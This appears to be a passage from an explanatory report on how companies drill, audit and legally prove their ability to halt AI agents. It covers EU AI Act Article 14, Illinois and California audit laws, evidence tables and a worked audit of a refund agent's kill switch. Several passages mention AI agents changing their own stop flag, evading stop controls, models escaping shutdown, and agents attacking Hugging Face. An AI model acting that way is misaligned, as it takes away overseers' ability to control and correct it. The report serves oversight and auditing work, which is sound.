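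The evidence on long periods of monitoring is older than the experiments above, which were too short to test an eight-hour shift. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley for the finding that people become less vigilant when they watch an automated system and step in only for exceptions. An operator can measure attention on its own night shift by occasionally planting a known bad case among the alerts and recording whether anyone catches it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also treats the quality of oversight as something to measure, and warns that people find it harder to intervene reliably as automated systems become more capable. An operator should therefore repeat these measurements after each major upgrade.

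Most of these experiments measured whether people accepted a wrong answer, whereas a stop often depends on someone noticing a problem that no system has flagged. None gave people a stop button and timed how long they took to press it. The results are a reason to test the people in the chain, but they cannot be used to estimate a particular company's failure rate.

### What laboratories and governments have published

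AI companies hold exercises. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* quotes OpenAI as saying that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which describes discussion exercises. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, reports that Anthropic declined to comment and that the companies' catastrophe planning focuses mainly on how to educate members of Congress. Neither account includes times or pass rates.

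The published government exercises were also mostly discussions. In an early one, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought more than 50 AI experts to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. According to SecurityWeek, the exercise's main aims were to find ways to share information, assess the participants' response procedures and identify improvements. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, offers a role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting (In-Q-Tel, 2026). It lasts 60 minutes, which is enough time to practise decisions but not to test whether a control works.

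In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents where more than 400 participants discussed exercises about failing agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may use tabletop exercises to decide what guidance to write next. Participants also warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond. Tabletop exercises are poorly suited to testing that because the simulated incident pauses while people discuss it.

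National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the voluntary October guidance, which NIST issued with CISA and the National Security Agency, calls for drills and for checking that shutdown mechanisms work before a restart. The guidance also suggests replaying the agent's recorded actions to confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident.

No AI laboratory appears to publish how long its drills take to get from the first harmful action to a confirmed stop. The closest figure is OpenAI's 35 seconds for Control Room, which covers only the execution of the stop on research models.

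The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asks companies whether they can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and whether they have successfully tested this in the past year. The question is useful, but a company can answer yes without disclosing how long the test took. Twelve hours is also a long time to allow, given that the July agents' whole attack on Hugging Face took less than three days.

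The most informative published times come from real incidents, such as the 40 minutes Google took with its red button and the two and a half hours OpenAI took to end a training run in September. Both companies had prepared a control in advance, and a realistic drill would have given both a chance to find the problem. KILLBENCH measures whether agents obey stop signals in web pages, so even the best results on it would not show how quickly a company can stop its own service.

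### The risk of causing an outage

The main objection to live drills is that stopping a real service can harm the people who use it. A drill could also trigger a hidden bug in the kill switch; Cloudflare's engineers accidentally triggered one in December 2025. After several unannounced drills, staff may assume that the next real alert is also a drill and respond slowly.

A fault that appears when somebody uses the stop switch in a drill would probably also appear in an emergency. In a drill, the company chooses the hour, engineers are ready to reverse the change, and no agent is causing harm. Without drills, the company may first discover the fault during an emergency.

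How often to hold drills also depends on what a failed stop would cost. Suppose a drill takes five of the shop's employees an hour each at $40 an hour, or $200 in total. If the switch failed in an emergency, the agent might run for two more hours and pay out another $6,000. With one emergency a year and a 10 percent chance that an untested switch fails, the expected loss is $600 a year. Even if drills removed that risk completely, the shop could justify at most three a year, and one or two would be more sensible. A laboratory whose agents could break into another company has far more to lose and should hold drills much more often.

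The operator of an ambulance dispatch system can test the full stop in a copy of the system and hold live drills on a small part of the service, with human dispatchers already handling the calls. It should not switch off the whole live system as a test. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, recommends working out beforehand what an operator can isolate without breaking the live service, and the consequences of doing nothing. A live drill can begin with the part that is safest to isolate.

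Practising narrow stops may also prevent unnecessary outages. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations that cannot tell how far an AI incident reaches may suspend more systems than they need to. Staff who have practised stopping only a chatbot's refunds have less reason to take the whole chatbot offline.

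## What auditors ask to see

A company that practises its stops every month may still have to convince customers, regulators or banks that the stops work. These outsiders did not see the drills, and the people who ran the drills had reasons to want a good result. An audit lets somebody with less at stake compare the company's claims with evidence.

### From claim to finding

Every audit needs a criterion, which is the law, standard or rule that the company should meet. The auditor gathers evidence to test the company's claim that it meets the criterion, then reports a finding. For example, the shop's rules let the engineer on duty stop the refund agent if the head of payments does not answer, and the shop claims that the engineer can do this at any hour. An auditor would read the duty rota, check who had access to the switch, have someone use it, and report any night when the claim was false.

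Auditors can report as a finding that a stop is too slow if a law, a contract or the company's own policy sets a time limit. Without such a criterion they can offer only an opinion, so it is hard for them to fail a company with vague rules.

Auditors examine a control's design to see whether it would meet the criterion if everyone followed the procedure. They separately examine its operating effectiveness, meaning whether it worked in practice over a period. OpenAI had both kinds of fault in September, when an automatic shutdown failed and staff had no clear procedure to fall back on.

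An auditor with the right documents may be able to judge a control's design in an afternoon, but needs examples from many dates to judge its operating effectiveness. A company that has had no emergency has no real stops to examine, so the auditor can look instead at more frequent events, such as alerts, shift changes, restarts and drills.

OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that "SOC 2 Type II evaluations" support its information security programme. SOC 2 is an American form of report on a company's controls. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers how they operated over a period. Such a report can give customers good evidence of how OpenAI protects model weights and customer data. It would not show that anyone can halt a model unless the auditor had also tested that.

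### Who does the checking

| Kind of check | Who does it | Usual criterion | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Employees who do not run the system | The company's own rules | The board has some assurance; outsiders may never see the report |
| Certification | An outside certification body | A standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | The company manages AI in the way the standard describes |
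| Conformity assessment | The provider or an outside body | A product law, such as the EU AI Act | The provider may sell the system |
| Independent frontier-AI audit | An outside firm hired by the developer | A law or the developer's safety framework | The developer substantially kept its promises |

Internal auditors can arrive unannounced and read almost anything, but they depend on the company for their jobs. A certification body is more independent, but it mainly examines how the company organises its work. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, covers stopping AI systems only in its guidance. A company could therefore be certified even if no outsider has ever watched it stop a model.

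Conformity assessment is the check that a provider must complete before selling a high-risk system in the EU. For most of the uses in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring, Article 43 lets the provider do the assessment itself. Some biometric systems need an assessment by an outside body, and AI in regulated products goes through the assessment procedure for the product. The high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Even after they apply, the company that sells a hiring system may be the only one that has checked its stop button.

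### What the rules say about stopping

The AI Act contains the most specific legal criterion. Paragraph 4(e) of *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets human overseers intervene in their operation or interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system "to a halt in a safe state". An auditor can divide this requirement into four parts.

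| Part of the criterion | What an auditor can check | What Article 14 does not specify |
|---|---|---|
| Human overseers | Whether named people have working access | How many people, or at what hours |
| Intervene or interrupt | Whether they can act while the system is running | When a partial stop is enough |
| A button or similar procedure | Whether the control works and staff can find it | How quickly it must take effect |
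| A halt in a safe state | What the system and its unfinished tasks do afterwards | What counts as safe for each system |

The requirement applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that a simple system needs a simple control. The provider may build an oversight measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to put in place. If the vendor of a hiring system supplies the stop button and the employer decides who may press it, an auditor who visits only one company will see only part of the control.

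Annex IV also requires the provider's technical documentation to assess the oversight measures that Article 14 calls for, and Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to describe them to the deployer. Perez objects that these provisions take effect before anyone uses the system, and that the only technical measures they name are those that help people interpret its outputs. The documentation should still cover the stop, because Article 14 requires one. But an auditor who asks to see a timed test will have to argue that it is needed to show that the stop works.

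Recital 73, part of the Act's introductory text, refers to built-in constraints that the system cannot override. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties on their own. Recital 73 gives an auditor a reason to ask whether an agent could change its own stop flag.

The standards are less demanding. NIST's voluntary risk management framework covers halting or discontinuing a system in MANAGE 2.4. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 suggests including a rollback plan and a way to turn features off in a documented plan for managing failures.

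The SEC's case against Knight Capital, brought under the US rule on brokers' access to markets, is an older example of enforcement from finance. An auditor who had asked to see the firm's procedure for halting its router could have discovered beforehand that none existed.

| Expectation | Where it comes from | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers can halt a high-risk system in a safe state | EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
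| Documentation and instructions cover the oversight measures | EU AI Act, Annex IV and Article 13(3)(d) | Law, from the same dates |
| The system cannot override its constraints | EU AI Act, recital 73 | Help in interpreting the law |
| The company has a rollback plan and can turn features off | ISO/IEC 42001 | Guidance in a standard |
| The company can halt or discontinue a system | NIST, MANAGE 2.4 | Voluntary framework |
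| Somebody with working access is on duty, and timed tests confirm it | Inference from the rules above | Audit practice |

The last row contains much of what a customer wants to know. An auditor can defend requesting these items as the natural way to test the other claims, but usually cannot cite a law that explicitly requires them.

### New audit laws in the United States

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audit requirement applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Earlier laws in California and New York require large developers to describe their use of third parties but do not require an audit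 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The audit covers only Section 10, which deals mainly with the developer's safety framework and published reports, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the Act's obligations in general. It does not cover the duty in Section 15 to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

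An auditor can use the developer's framework to ask about stopping a system, although Section 10 does not mention it. The developer must publish and comply with the framework, which has to describe how the developer responds to critical safety incidents and handles models that get around oversight. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementing the framework. The auditor could reasonably ask whether those people can order a halt and whether they have ever done so.

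An auditor could use OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* as the criterion. OpenAI says it documents why it accepts a model's remaining risks, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. The auditor could ask for those conditions, who watches for them and what staff did the last time one occurred. OpenAI also defines loss of control to include losing the ability to shut a model down. However, the framework's sections on loss of control and incident response set no time limit for a shutdown, so even a very slow one would not clearly violate them.

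The Illinois auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations;
- the internal controls;
- the methods and the kinds of information the auditor used;
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor must sign the audit report. A developer that fails to commission an audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, the first fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so publicity may matter more than the fine.

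The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Act as part of a move from requiring companies to document their processes to requiring them to show that the processes work. That describes the aim well, but the Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and does not specify how much testing the auditor must do, so an auditor who mostly read documents might comply.

California regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. It enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public registry, and from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may check the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. Their reports must state whether the company has "implemented and adhered to" its internal safety protocols, as far as the audit covers them. That wording covers operation as well as design. Auditors must also suggest a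 fix for each deficiency where appropriate, and keep their supporting documents for at least ten years.

The other law concerns independent verification organisations, which are auditors the state has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for recognising them. The law expressly does not require developers to hire one. If somebody sues a developer over harm from its system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This gives developers some reason to pay for an audit.

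The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers the whole country but is also voluntary. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Perez, it recommends that each company have its own controls and a team to check them, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and give a board committee a role. He finds nothing in it about halting an AI system.

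| Instrument | Must a developer hire an auditor? | What the auditor examines | Does it name stop capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028, if it is large | Compliance with Section 10 and internal controls | No |
| California AB 1405 | No | Controls needed to comply with state law | No |
| California SB 813 | No | Risks of an AI system or model | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitment | Not set out in detail | No |

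A developer can fill this gap by putting a specific promise about stopping its systems in its own framework. In Illinois, an auditor would then have to check this otherwise voluntary promise.

### Evidence for ten claims

No single kind of evidence is enough to support a claim about stopping an AI system. A document proves that somebody wrote a rule, and a log can show whether people followed it. An interview can show whether the person responsible knows about the rule. A live test shows whether the control works, but only under the conditions tested.

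In the table, "law" means a legal duty, even if it is not yet in force; "standard" means published guidance; and "practice" means something an auditor would infer from ordinary audit methods.

| Claim | Document | Log | Interview | Live test | Sign of failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An on-call engineer can halt the agent at 3 a.m. | Rota and authority record | Access rights on past nights | Engineer explains her first steps | Unannounced stop at night | Someone on the rota has no access | Practice |
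| The overseer can halt a high-risk system | Instructions for use | Earlier stops | Overseer says when she would act | Overseer uses the button | She has to file a ticket | Law (EU) |
| A halted high-risk system reaches a safe state | Written definition of that state | Unfinished tasks after earlier stops | Staff who take over the work | Stop with test tasks under way | Tasks whose status nobody knows | Law (EU) |
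| A large developer follows its incident procedure | Published framework and internal plan | Severity ratings and actions taken | Incident commander | Planted incident | Incidents that nobody rated | Law (Illinois) |
| The company can return to an earlier version | Rollback plan | Past rollbacks | Release engineer | Restore a full release in a copy | An old model with a new prompt | Standard (ISO) |
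| The agent cannot change its stop control | List of the agent's permissions | Attempts to reach the control | Engineer who maintains it | Agent tries to evade it in isolation | A shared password | Practice, with support from recital 73 |
| Serious alerts lead to a decision within 30 minutes | Company's alert policy | Times of alerts and orders | Responder in a late case | Planted alert | Alerts closed without a reason | Practice |
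| Nobody is punished for an honest mistaken stop | Policy against reprisals | Later reviews and job changes | Staff, without their managers | None | Fewer shifts after a false alarm | Practice |
| One person cannot restart the service alone | Restart rules | Approvals and restart times | Second approver explains what she checked | One person attempts a restart in a copy | Approval dated after the restart | Practice |
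| The vendor will stop its model on request | Contract | Earlier requests | Vendor's duty staff | Night call and test stop | Nobody answers | Practice |

A contradiction between two kinds of evidence is often more useful than either alone. If the policy sets a 30-minute limit for decisions but the logs contain several that took two hours, the auditor can ask the responders what delayed them. They may have been asleep or waiting for a manager whose approval the policy does not require.

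The auditor should choose cases from the monitoring tool's full list of alerts. If the company instead hands over a folder of successful stops, the auditor learns little about alerts that should have led to a stop but did not. If a company had 400 serious alerts in a year and stopped the system after four of them, examining only those four stops would leave out 99 percent of the decisions.

Interviews should go beyond asking whether somebody has completed a training course. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, makes this point in Andrews's article *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* with the example of a judge, who has plenty of legal training but may not know how to weigh advice from an AI system. An auditor can give the overseer a past case with the outcome removed and ask what she would do. Her answer is better evidence than a certificate, although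 she may act differently when tired and alone on a night shift.

### One claim from sample to finding

Suppose the shop's bank wants an independent audit before it lets the refund agent keep issuing refunds. The audit covers the past twelve months. The shop claims that an on-call engineer can halt the agent at 3 a.m.

The auditor uses the shop's authority record as the criterion. It lets the engineer on duty stop refunds when the head of payments has not answered within five minutes. For this to be possible on a given night, an engineer must be on duty, answer the phone, know that she may stop the agent, and have permission to set the refund flag, and the flag must work.

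The auditor first compares the rota with the payroll, in case someone has edited the rota since. She then draws 30 of the period's 365 nights at random. The shop doesn't choose the nights, and she doesn't tell it beforehand which ones she will examine. If the claim were false on a tenth of the nights, there would be only about a 4 percent chance of it holding on all 30 she drew.

For each of the 30 nights, the auditor looks up the name of the engineer on duty, the permissions that engineer held, and how quickly the engineer answered any calls. Nobody missed a call, but on three nights the engineer on duty, the same new employee each time, had no permission to set the refund flag.

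Three failures in 30 is a rate of 10 percent, but with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percent. The rota and the permission records are both files, so the auditor uses a short program to compare them for the whole year. She finds the same fault on 22 nights, or 6 percent.

Sampling is still useful for evidence that a person has to review, such as recorded calls, but it is a poor way to find short-lived faults. If one engineer had lacked permission for a single week, 30 random nights would have had only about a 45 percent chance of including any night from that week.

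In interviews, the new engineer says she thought she had permission. She had never tried the switch because nobody had asked her to. Two colleagues describe the five-minute rule correctly, so most of the staff seem to know about their authority.

In a live test agreed with the finance director, the auditor phones the engineer on duty at 3:05 on a Thursday morning and asks her to stop refunds. The agent is issuing test refunds to an account the shop owns. The engineer sets the flag at 3:09, and the last refund reaches the payment company at 3:12. This shows that the switch works when someone with permission uses it.

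The shop objects that the new engineer could have phoned a colleague. If that were a real arrangement, it would make the fault less serious, so the auditor asks for evidence. The auditor keeps the finding because the rota lists no second engineer, the new engineer did not know whom to call, and the head of payments, who could have ordered the stop, has no login for the system.

| Part of the finding | What the auditor writes |
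|---|---|
| Criterion | The engineer on duty may stop refunds if the head of payments does not answer within five minutes |
| What happened | On 22 of 365 nights, the engineer on duty had no permission to set the refund flag |
| Cause | Managers add people to the rota without checking their permissions |
| Possible effect | 300 wrong refunds, or $15,000, between 3 a.m. and 8 a.m. at one a minute |
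| Conclusion | The switch worked when tested, but the claim was false on 6 percent of nights |
| Correction | The rota software refuses anyone without the permission; the auditor checks again in three months |

The auditor should label the $15,000 as an estimate of what could have happened, since no fault occurred on those nights. The shop should also apply the correction to its other rotas. A new clerk who cannot open the payment company's website would cause a similar problem after a stop.

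### Where audits fall short

Auditing companies against their own promises can reward those that promise less. A developer that commits in its framework to halting any model within a minute may fail if a halt takes two, while one that commits only to "appropriate action" will probably pass. Illinois limits this a little by requiring large developers to publish each material change to their framework within 30 days and explain it, so outsiders can see when a promise is weakened. But this doesn't help if the developer never made a specific promise. Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring each framework to include a maximum time for halting a model and the auditor to watch a test.

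Restricted access is another problem. The Illinois Act gives auditors all "materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted documents. It does not expressly let them test a live system or interview staff, and a developer could argue that neither is a "material". For security, the developer may also require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are understandable for files that describe how to break into a laboratory, but comparing thousands of log entries without notes would be slow and error-prone.

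The public and the state see less than the auditor does. The developer publishes a redacted version within 30 days of receiving the report and sends that version to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. Another part of the Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials might sometimes obtain them. A regulator that cannot insist on seeing the full report will struggle to tell whether a redaction protects a secret or hides a bad result.

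California's AB 1405 offers a partial remedy by requiring auditors to disclose anything within the audit's scope that they did not examine, along with any material gaps in access or evidence. A reader would then know whether the auditor had seen anybody stop a model. Illinois requires a description of the methods and information used, which should reveal the same thing if the auditor writes it carefully.

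The developer usually chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope to win next year's contract. Illinois bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits fees that depend on the result. AB 1405 also prevents auditors from examining controls they designed and from seeking a job with the company during the audit. Anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the company must wait 12 months before auditing it. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts, but Section 10 of the Illinois Act does not limit how many years a developer may keep the same auditor.

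Even an investigator who charges nothing may depend on the company. An article on the California State Senate's *In The News* page reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators spent them on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. This does not mean they were biased, and their report contained plenty that was embarrassing for OpenAI. But a small nonprofit may be unable to repeat such work if the company refuses to pay, and a model might overlook behaviour that is typical of its own family. Using another company's model for part of the analysis would be a good check, if OpenAI allowed a rival to process the files.

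Few people know enough about frontier models to judge whether a stop would work on one, and many of them have worked for the companies that need auditing, so stricter independence rules make the shortage worse. AB 1405 lets licensed accountants satisfy many of its requirements by following their own professional standards. Accountants are well qualified to check whether a rota matches a list of permissions, but they would probably need a security specialist to find out whether an agent could alter the permissions.

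The standards are also incomplete. AB 1405 directs auditors to follow widely recognised ones only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Under SB 813, California will convene working groups to identify standards, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know what is practical, but their employers share an interest in tests that are easy to pass. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before the Illinois duty begins. This would also help auditors find out which tests are feasible, at a time when a failure has no legal consequences.

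An annual report can also go out of date quickly. A developer may release several models and replace its serving software before the next audit, and a test of the old system provides little evidence about the new one. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and Perez notes that OpenAI committed to the same arrangement. An embedded evaluator could watch a real stop and examine the alerts that led to no action. But an evaluator who works with the same engineers every day may become reluctant to criticise them, so a company would still need occasional visits from an auditor who does not know them.
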